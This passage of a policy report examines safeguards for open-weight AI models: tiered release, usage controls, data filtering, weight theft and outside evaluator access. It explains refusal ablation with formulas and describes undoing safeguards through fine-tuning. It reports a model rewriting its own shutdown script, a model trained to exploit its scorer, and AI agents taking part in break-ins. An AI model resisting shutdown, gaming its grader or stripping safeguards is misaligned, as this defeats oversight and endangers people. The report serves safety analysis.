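| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against its red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without outside filters, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval by its ethics committee |
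| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for each area rather than from an overall ranking. This is sensible because a model can be mediocre overall and still be the best available at one dangerous task.

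At L2, DeepSeek only has to consider a phased rollout. A model's tier can also change while DeepSeek waits to release it. Suppose a new model scores 50 on a hacking test and the strongest open-weight model scores 45, which puts the new model in L2. DeepSeek holds it back for three months, and in that time a rival publishes a model that scores 52. The held-back model is now in L1 and needs only the standard procedures, although it is as dangerous as before. This follows from judging models by marginal risk, and it allows the same slow upward drift that Wallace and colleagues warned about. L3 has a firmer test, but few models will reach that tier as long as open-weight developers remain several months behind.

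The people who decide mostly work for DeepSeek. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders will therefore have trouble telling a strict decision from a lenient one.

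### What the hosted stage misses

While a developer hosts a model, it observes the model's behavior with filters that won't be released with the weights. Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model that tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. If DeepSeek had judged the weights by the filtered service, it would have underestimated the rate of this behavior by a factor of more than three.

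The logs also miss the most patient attackers. Someone who knows the weights will be public in twelve days has no reason to try out a crime on a service that keeps records. The developer mainly catches people who are careless or in a hurry, so finding little misuse during the hosted stage is weak evidence that the open model will cause little harm.

A developer can get closer to the conditions of an open-weight release by letting users fine-tune the hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that a developer using this as a step towards open weights will usually not want to restrict the training data, because the aim is to see what people do with the model when nothing stops them. Leaving the data unrestricted makes the stage more informative but more dangerous, although the developer can still end it.

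Researchers have proposed some steps even closer to a download, but these aren't yet practical for leading models. In a split deployment, users run part of the model and the developer keeps the remaining layers on its own server. This is slow because the two parts must exchange data for every token, and nobody knows how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Developers could also publish an encrypted model that can process only inputs they have encrypted. Existing software for this handles models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

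### After the upload

A developer can reverse every step of a staged weight release except the last, which is publishing the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people would use or change the public model. The model's download page has since shown 410,074 downloads in one month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned versions. Before the public release, the vetting of security partners limited access to the model for about two weeks.

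If a developer discovers after publication that a model crosses one of its red lines, then under the framework by Tse and colleagues the developer can only turn to hosting companies, distribution sites and the people who defend likely targets.

What a staged weight release can achieve therefore has two parts:

value = chance of stopping × harm avoided by never publishing + chance of going ahead × harm avoided by publishing later

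Suppose, with invented numbers, that never publishing a model would avoid 100 units of harm and publishing it two weeks late would avoid 5. If the developer is certain to publish, staged release avoids 5 units. If there is a 10% chance that the developer will stop, staged release avoids an expected 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 units, and 10 of those units come from the chance of stopping. A short pause by a developer willing to cancel can therefore avoid more harm than a somewhat longer pause by one with a fixed release date. In a staged closed release, the provider can still withdraw the model after the last stage if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

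Open-weight developers have reasons to release their models anyway. Researchers, small companies and defenders all lose something while they wait for access, as Hugging Face would have in July without GLM-5.2.

### What a delay is worth

If a developer does go ahead, the benefit depends on how much defenders can do before attackers get the model. Closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives some warning. Let D be the number of months defenders need to prepare after that happens, and L the number of months before an open-weight model matches it. For a while after that, attackers have an unrestricted model and defenders aren't ready:

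exposure = D − L, or zero if L is larger than D

AISI put L at four to seven months for hacking. If defenders need six months, the exposure runs from two months to none. The result is much more sensitive to D than that range suggests:

| Months defenders need (D) | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 6 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
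| 24 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 |

Nobody has a good single figure for D. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. If everyone installed the fix on the day it came out, D would be about three months, and the closed models' lead would be long enough. But a hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve an update to a scanner, and some factory equipment never gets updates.

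Using an average hides this. Suppose half of all targets need 2 months, 30% need 6 and 20% need 18. The average is 6.4 months, so if L is 5, the formula gives an exposure of 1.4 months. But if we calculate exposure separately for each group, it is zero for the fastest, 1 month for the middle group and 13 months for the slowest. The average exposure is then 2.9 months, about twice as much, and nearly all of it falls on the slowest organisations.

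A developer that holds back its weights for a further S months reduces the exposure to D − L − S. If D is 12 and L is 4, Z.ai's two-week delay would shorten it from eight months to about seven and a half. Defenders gain the full two weeks only if no rival releases an equivalent open-weight model sooner. If a rival releases one after six days, they gain only those six days.

In a fully open-weight world, defenders would get no warning from more advanced closed models, so L would be zero and they would have only the S months that the developer chose to wait. In a fully centralized world, a provider could keep the ability from the general public until defenders were ready, which would prevent all D months of exposure. For a developer that always publishes in the end, staged release therefore retains S ÷ D of its value in the open-weight world. If D is six months, Z.ai's two-week wait retains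 about 8% of the value and Moonshot's twelve-day wait about 7%. A developer would have to wait three months to retain half.

Such a wait could hurt a developer's business. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models at its release. If Moonshot had waited three months instead of twelve days, the model would have been about 143 days behind, and a competitor might have taken its place as the leading open-weight model. A developer would probably accept such a delay only if its rivals waited too or if the model had an unusually dangerous ability.

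The formula leaves out several things that matter:

- It measures months, not damage. One month of exposure to a model that can take over a hospital network is worse than a year of exposure to one that writes better spam.
- It counts from the moment when defenders start working. If they don't hear about a new ability for two months, they have lost two months of L.
- It assumes that preparation comes to an end. If a more capable model appears every three months and each takes six months to prepare for, defenders are always working on two at once.
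- It ignores misuse of the closed model itself, by customers who get around the filters or by someone who steals the weights.
- For some dangers, particularly in biology, there may be nothing like a patch, and D could be many years.

Limited access to a closed model may also make L longer. Developers who want to distil a model need many of its answers, which are hard to get while only a few vetted organisations can use it. A provider that restricts its most dangerous model to selected partners for two months may also delay its imitators. The length of this delay depends on how much open-weight developers rely on distillation, which is still disputed.

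### Choosing who goes first

A provider with a closed model can decide how long each stage of a release lasts. Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and written working exploits without human guidance. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare their defences before the public got the model, as Thinking Machines recounts. The software industry has long handled individual flaws in the same way, by giving the maker time to ship a fix before the flaw becomes public.

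The best measure of such a programme would be the number of flaws for which partners produced a fix and users installed it. Developers tend to announce the number of flaws found, which indicates how dangerous the model is but not how much safer anyone has become.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's two-week restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require before organisations can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. In a centralized world, registration can keep working for years, but it also gives two companies a lasting say over who may use the best security tools.

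Developers will sometimes choose badly when deciding who gets early access. Hugging Face got into OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders only after OpenAI's agents had attacked it, even though it is well known and well connected. A regional hospital, or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software, would be much less likely to get in.

A provider also has reasons to favour the wrong partners. Large customers are easy to vet and pay well, and early access gives them an advantage over their competitors. The best partners for safety are those whose work protects the most other people, such as a browser maker whose fixes protect everyone who uses the browser, rather than a bank that patches only its own systems. A provider can't admit everyone who asks, because each additional partner adds people who could misuse or leak the access.

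The provider can avoid part of this problem by sharing what the model finds instead of the model itself, as in Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects. Maintainers receive a list of bugs without needing vetting or expensive hardware, and nobody gets a new tool for attack. This is useful in both worlds, although in the open-weight one maintainers still have to fix the bugs before the weights are uploaded.

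Governments can also decide who gets access, and they may have aims other than defence. The American order of June 2026 sorted users of Anthropic's models by nationality, so it denied access even to foreign security teams with good records. Chinese teams helped Z.ai find flaws in the Linux kernel and other software used worldwide, so they knew about the flaws before most of the people at risk. A government that learns early of an unpatched flaw can warn its own hospitals or keep the flaw secret for its spies to use.

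Toh and Jain compare three ways to decide who belongs in which tier of access. Developers can assign the tiers themselves, which is fast, but nobody checks their decisions. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries more authority but is slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body that would publish its criteria and audit developers' evidence. It would have less commercial interest in the outcome than a provider. It would also need to work quickly, because a defender with a six-month head start gains nothing from an accreditation that takes six months.

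### Before the first stage

All these schemes begin when somebody outside the company gets access. Choosing early partners carefully therefore cannot prevent accidents during internal use or testing, such as the break-ins of 2026, whether or not the weights are ever made public.

Developers have begun to make the first decision earlier, before or during training. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, Liu reports, and Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. A pause in training delays everything that follows, including the developer's own use of the model. A less drastic option is to treat employees as the first stage. A few employees get the model on machines with no internet connection and full logging, and the rest get it only after someone without a stake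 in the schedule has read the logs. An open-weight developer could do this just as easily as a closed one.

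## Usage controls and safeguards built into the weights

Once staged release has settled who gets a model and when, developers rely on two kinds of protection against misuse. The provider applies usage controls outside the model by checking who its customers are, screening requests and answers, searching its logs for abuse, closing accounts and guarding the weights against theft. Training builds other safeguards into the weights. The model may have learned to refuse certain requests, or may never have learned certain facts. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the built-in safeguards but not the usage controls.

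### Controls that need a provider

Tse and colleagues based their framework on a general one for managing the risks of advanced models, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2026. Many of the general framework's measures work only if the developer can restrict access, monitor use or undo a release. Tse and colleagues marked the measures that stop working once weights are public and looked for substitutes. For models of intermediate risk, the general framework relied on identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All of these fail for open-weight models because they require users to access the model through the developer.

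| Control | What a provider does | Once the weights are public | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Turns away customers it can't identify | Nobody asks who is running a local copy | Checks by download sites and hosting companies |
| Filters | Runs a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers | The user leaves the program out | Filters published with the weights, for users who want them |
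| Monitoring | Searches its logs for patterns of abuse | The developer has no logs | Abuse seen on hosted copies and closed services |
| Account bans | Ends a customer's access | There is no account to close | Hosts end service, and download sites remove uploads |
| Protection from theft | Keeps the weights on guarded machines | Anyone can have the released model without stealing it | Protection of versions the developer has not released |

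Z.ai earns money from open-weight models, so its agreement that these controls fail is more credible than the same statement from a closed-model competitor. But The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the model that refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks.

Comparisons of models' abilities leave out usage controls. As TechInformed points out, when the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3 with the leading US models, they tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Those safeguards are on in the versions sold to customers, so a criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from the closed models than their scores suggest. K3's safeguards, by contrast, didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

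Filters keep some value in the open-weight world when the person running the model wants them. A school that installs an open-weight model has its own reasons to block dangerous answers and can use a filter such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Tse and colleagues expect such add-ons to prevent accidental misuse and discourage unskilled users, although anyone with the weights can switch them off. Usage controls keep almost none of their value against deliberate misuse by someone with suitable hardware.

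Watermarks also depend on who runs the model. A provider can add a hidden statistical pattern to text, or a label to an image, before the output leaves its servers. Someone running the model locally can skip that step, and further training can remove a watermark built into the weights. When open-weight and centralized models are both in use, readers who get used to seeing marks on machine-made text may mistake unmarked machine-made text for human work.

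### What download sites and hosts can still do

Companies that distribute and host open-weight models can take over identity checks and monitoring, and Tse and colleagues consider these companies the main remaining points of control. A download site such as Hugging Face can ask users to identify themselves, remove a model, or label copies with the safeguards removed. China's cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and to tell users what security duties they take on when they download a model.

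A download site can record who downloads a file but not what they do with it, and it can't stop them from passing it on. GLM-5.3 is downloaded about 410,000 times a month. If one downloader in 100,000 posted the file elsewhere, about four more copies would be outside the site's control each month. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's use restrictions don't reliably carry over to modified versions that people upload.

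Hosting companies have more power, because a company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts just as a closed provider can. For a model as large as K3, this covers most ordinary users. However, a customer rejected by nineteen hosts that screen requests can still go to a twentieth that doesn't. A developer could narrow this gap through its licence. Moonshot, for example, could require screening in the separate agreement it already requires from businesses that sell access to K3. Honest hosts would comply, and Moonshot could sue some of the others.

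Some researchers hope to give developers back more direct control by encrypting the weights so that the model runs only on chips with an authorised key. Nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of the leading models. If it worked, developers could refuse permission to run the model even after users had downloaded it, so users would lose much of the independence they choose open weights for.

### Why some built-in safeguards come off easily

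After pretraining a model on trillions of tokens, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples and rewarding it for declining them. This leaves the model's knowledge of the dangerous subjects in the weights, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training.

Unlearning goes further and tries to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. One such method, circuit-breaking, trains the model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal activity. According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it, and a very small amount of further training, even on unrelated material, has restored it.

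With data filtering, the developer leaves documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data. An attacker who later tampers with the weights has no hidden knowledge to uncover and must teach the model the subject from the beginning.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes filtering harder to undo. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on certain areas of biology. They chose knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

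To build the filter, they had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter flagged any training document that contained two or more of the terms. The strict version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in that final set and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the loss there to 4.96%. The review took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

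The standard test of this knowledge has four answer choices per question, and O'Brien and colleagues found that anyone who always picked the longest one would score 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Those models' scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

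O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. In earlier studies, such methods usually failed within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit-breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to weaken this safeguard by accident.

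#### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

The main limit of filtering is that a user can supply the information the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Models with both filtering and circuit-breaking did badly even with the summary, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied summaries.

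O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the dangerous text with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a model that searches hundreds of papers, works out which ones matter and explains them to someone without training.

Filtering also seems to work only for removing knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with a crime almost anywhere. If they are right, no filter will produce a model without bad tendencies.

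### The price of undoing a filter

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but the 305 million tokens were only about 1/1,800 of the tokens in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026) estimate that one such attack takes nearly ten hours on a single data-centre chip and costs about $50. If an attack needed the same share of the original training for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, which costs $7 million to $14 million in rented computing power, it would cost roughly $4,000 to $8,000.

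The training text may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection, whose makers had spent more than $200,000 on it and the matching tests. Someone who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous biology would have to gather the material and know which parts were correct. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be the real obstacle, but nobody has measured how good the text has to be.

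For some models, the data left out of training is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AISI, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biology models, excluded viruses from the training data as a precaution. To measure the effect, Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

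The filter worked moderately well. As the models grew, predictions for viral proteins improved only 36% as much with the filter as without it, while predictions for other proteins improved 99% as much. One family of viruses accounted for most of the difference, and for some other families, models trained with the filter predicted almost as well as those trained without it. Further training on the excluded sequences, which are in public databases, restored the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79.

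#### Suppression during training

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false facts about the filtered subject, with no clear benefit. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got better results with a different method, which they tested using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used part of the removed text for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

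They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of one trained on everything. The table gives the results in millions of tokens:

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering plus unlearning afterwards | Filtering plus suppression during training | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
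| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The advantage over filtering grows quickly with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little text, and training a model of that size on it takes about half a minute on one H100. The larger models were also trained on far more text. Relative to that text, the attack needed no more data for the largest model (about 0.01%) than for the smallest (about 0.02%), though Glarou and Jaggi had used a weaker setting for the largest. Suppression also did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep.

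Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models resisted tampering for about 100,000 tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted it for hundreds of millions. The two results aren't directly comparable because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which improves as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions about specific facts. A figure for tamper resistance therefore makes sense only alongside the test used to measure it.

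Filtering can also fail from the start. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering was ineffective in one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that filters for narrow scientific topics have done worse than filters for whole fields. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell why one filter worked and another didn't. A developer may not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and fixing it then means starting the run again.

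| Rank | Safeguard | Resistance to tampering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filtering plus suppression during training | Up to 20 times that of filtering alone | Tested only on small models, with medicine as the subject |
| 2 | Filtering of training data | Up to 10,000 steps in the best test | Users can supply the missing knowledge |
| 3 | Unlearning after training | Usually a few hundred steps or fewer | Mostly hides the knowledge |
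| 4 | Refusal training | Very little, and harmless training can weaken it | Leaves the knowledge in place |

An attacker can undo all four safeguards, and once someone publishes a modified copy, anyone can use it. How soon that happens depends on demand as well as cost. Versions without refusals are common, partly because many users find refusals annoying. Far fewer people want a model with its virology knowledge restored, and those who do have reasons to keep it to themselves. A filter that costs $50 to undo may therefore protect against unskilled attackers for longer than that cost suggests, although nobody has tracked how long it takes for someone to publish a version with the filtered knowledge restored.

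### What Moonshot's filter achieved

Moonshot used filtering to guard against hacking, rather than biological misuse, in one of the most capable open-weight models. It had noticed that its models got steadily better at exploiting software flaws with further training, although nobody had set out to teach them this. Maier says the company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the model it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

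To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for K3.

The filter therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the further training had added, or about one-sixth, and doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker trying to exploit ten flaws could expect about eight successes instead of nine, which would hardly slow them down. Even with the cuts, the model matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

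Moonshot did better by its own stated standard, which is that it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored just below that, but would have been the best open-weight model on the test without the filter. Assuming Moonshot would have released the stronger version, the filter lowered the best open-weight score by 4.8 points. These are the company's own figures from an in-house test, so outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models.

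One likely reason filtering did less here than in the biology experiments is that hacking and programming overlap heavily. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how it lets an attacker in, and a model trained on millions of ordinary repairs will learn much of what an attacker needs. *Open Technical Problems* lists offensive hacking among the abilities for which nobody yet knows whether filtering can work.

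Moonshot's test also gives the model the code and a hint, so success depends more on using information than on recalling facts, and the filtered biology models did well under those conditions too. Finally, Moonshot filtered late in training, so the filtering couldn't affect what K3 had already learned. A model filtered from the first token might lose more of its hacking ability, but it would probably also lose more of the programming ability that most customers pay for.

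Developers can probably use filtering to withhold specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need. For a skill that grows out of ordinary work, making the model safer also makes it less useful, which affects defenders as well as attackers. For example, Moonshot hopes security teams will audit old code with K3.1 Pro, but those teams also have the weaker version.

### When a provider is watching

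In the centralized world, usage controls already stop much of the misuse that filtering would prevent. What filtering adds depends on how much gets past them:

extra misuse prevented = share that gets past the usage controls × share of that which fails because the model lacks the knowledge

Suppose filtering prevents 30% of misuse in the open-weight world, where attackers can retrain the model. Suppose it also prevents 60% of the misuse that gets past a closed provider's usage controls, since customers there can't retrain the model freely. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

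| World | Share that gets past usage controls | Share of that which filtering defeats | Extra misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Centralized, poor controls | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Centralized, fair controls | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Centralized, good controls | 5% | 60% | 3% |

If the provider has good usage controls, filtering is only a tenth as valuable in the centralized world as in the open-weight one. If those controls let through more than a quarter of misuse, filtering keeps more than half its value. Unlike usage controls, filtering therefore contributes most where weights are public, even though attackers can defeat it more easily there.

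It is unclear how well usage controls work in practice. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards for many kinds of request, in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A provider can block each jailbreak after learning of it, but may not learn of those that attackers keep secret. The Decoder reports an accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. If it did, it got past Anthropic's controls on a large scale. Staff also make mistakes. OpenAI's responders let a hacking evaluation continue after an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge still lacks it when a filter is down or the person on call misjudges an alarm.

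For the worst dangers, stopping even an additional 3% of attempts may be worthwhile. If a hundred people a year tried to get help with a biological weapon and five got past the controls, filtering would stop three of those five.

Filtering also hinders legitimate users less in a centralized world, because the provider can give the knowledge back to people it trusts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting verified users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing material, while everyone else gets the model alone. A vaccine researcher could then work almost normally. A filtered model can still use information supplied to it, which is filtering's main weakness in an open-weight model but becomes useful when a provider controls the supply. Maiwald and colleagues describe another way to limit the knowledge to trusted users. During training, a developer confines the dangerous knowledge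 to a small part of the model, then removes that part from the public version. So far researchers have shown this only in fairly small models.

### Theft of the weights

Theft removes every usage control at once and leaves only the safeguards in the weights. How much filtering helps then depends on the thief. It would hardly slow down a government capable of breaking into a leading AI company, which can usually also hire biologists, obtain training text and pay for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. Filtering would help more if the stolen weights then leaked to the public. With the numbers above, a 5% chance of such a leak would raise what filtering adds from 3% to 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 4.4%. This somewhat understates the benefit, because a leaked model stays in circulation for years.

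Preventing the theft matters far more to a closed provider, because every other usage control depends on it. The size of the file helps by slowing the theft. Copying K3's 1,400 GB over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second would take about three hours. If the provider limits outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, it would take sixteen days, during which someone may notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, because answers are mostly text. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025. They don't protect against an employee who can change the settings, and since the break-ins of 2026 providers also have to consider that the intruder could be one of their own models.

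Open-weight developers can't protect a published model from theft, but they still have unpublished weights to guard. During the days or weeks of a staged release, a leak would end the delay early. Moonshot also trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts, since it reported that version's score. If Moonshot has kept the file and someone steals and posts it, anyone could download the model that solves 90.5% of the tasks, without having to undo the filter.

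## Measures taken by people outside the developer

People outside the developer can do a good deal to reduce harm from AI. Some, such as banks and DNA manufacturers, control the places where harm would occur and don't need the model. Others, such as safety researchers and security teams, need the model itself so they can study it or run it for their own protection. When a model is closed, the security that protects its weights from theft also keeps these people out.

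### What researchers do with weights

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an outsider can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to fine-tune the model and calculate how a change in each weight would alter an answer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access for as long as they keep the file.

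Andy Arditi and colleagues used such access for *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of 13 open-weight chat models. As a model processes a request, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, or vector. They averaged the vectors for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

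Then they removed from every internal vector x the part that points in the direction of r:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one. After this edit, the models complied with most harmful requests. When the researchers instead added r to the vectors for harmless requests, the models refused those requests. Nobody can calculate or delete r by sending prompts.

The result showed developers how fragile refusal training is, but it also gave everyone else an easy way to remove refusals. People call models edited this way "abliterated". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

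An experiment at Anthropic compared what people find with and without access to a model's weights and training data. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. Four teams then looked for the problem. The three with access found the aim, and the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and the successful teams relied heavily on the training data. Open-weight developers rarely publish that data, so someone who downloads a model usually has only part of what those teams had.

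Outsiders can discover some problems without access to a model's weights. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out what had changed inside a model, other researchers reproduced the effect in open-weight Qwen models, where they could locate and suppress the internal direction responsible. Only OpenAI's staff could do the same for GPT-4o, because its weights are not public.

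Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outside testers attack a model with the same public tools that criminals would use. But renting the eighteen H100s needed to hold Kimi K3 costs about $860 a day at $2 per chip-hour, so many university groups will study smaller models and hope that the findings carry over.

### Access as a favour

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex, a model for writing code. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted about a hundred research papers that had used Codex, and the shutdown would have made their experiments impossible to repeat. After complaints, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers who applied for access, but it could have refused.

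The scheme that researchers applied to still exists and offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for twelve months, for use on publicly available models, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. A full-length run on AISI's cyber ranges cost $85 with a leading Anthropic model, so $1,000 would pay for eleven runs at that price. In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), that offer is for mathematicians and scientists in general and doesn't include the weights and training data that people who study AI mainly ask for. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that keeping the weights private helps to prevent misuse, and the 6,500 edited models on Hugging Face give that argument some support.

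Invited evaluators have often had little more access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They want the depth of access to rise with the stakes, from prompts alone for a minor update to full white-box access for a model with a sharp jump in ability. They acknowledge that an evaluator could leak a method for defeating the filters, and that even next-token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. They think temporary accounts, audit trails and interfaces that allow analysis without handing over the weights can probably manage these risks, though some of the more private technical methods still work poorly on large models.

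Running their own copy of a model also lets defenders keep sensitive data in-house. When Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 to analyse July's break-in, it avoided the closed models' refusals and kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, on its own machines. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. Even defenders whom a provider exempts from its filters still have to send it their most sensitive records, and in a fully centralized world they would have no alternative.

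### Deep access by invitation

Providers can answer that vetted outsiders don't need to download a model if they can work inside the company. In September 2026, after the break-ins, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators with access like an employee's. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter that set conditions for this access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), which reported both developments.

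Anthropic's programme came closer to the promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has started work with employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members use company laptops and offices, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff.

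In November, OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for embedded assessments (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ, and two of the four published theirs in some detail: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Size and length | What the outsiders may examine | Limits on publication |
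|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can | Anthropic has no veto, but may require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data |
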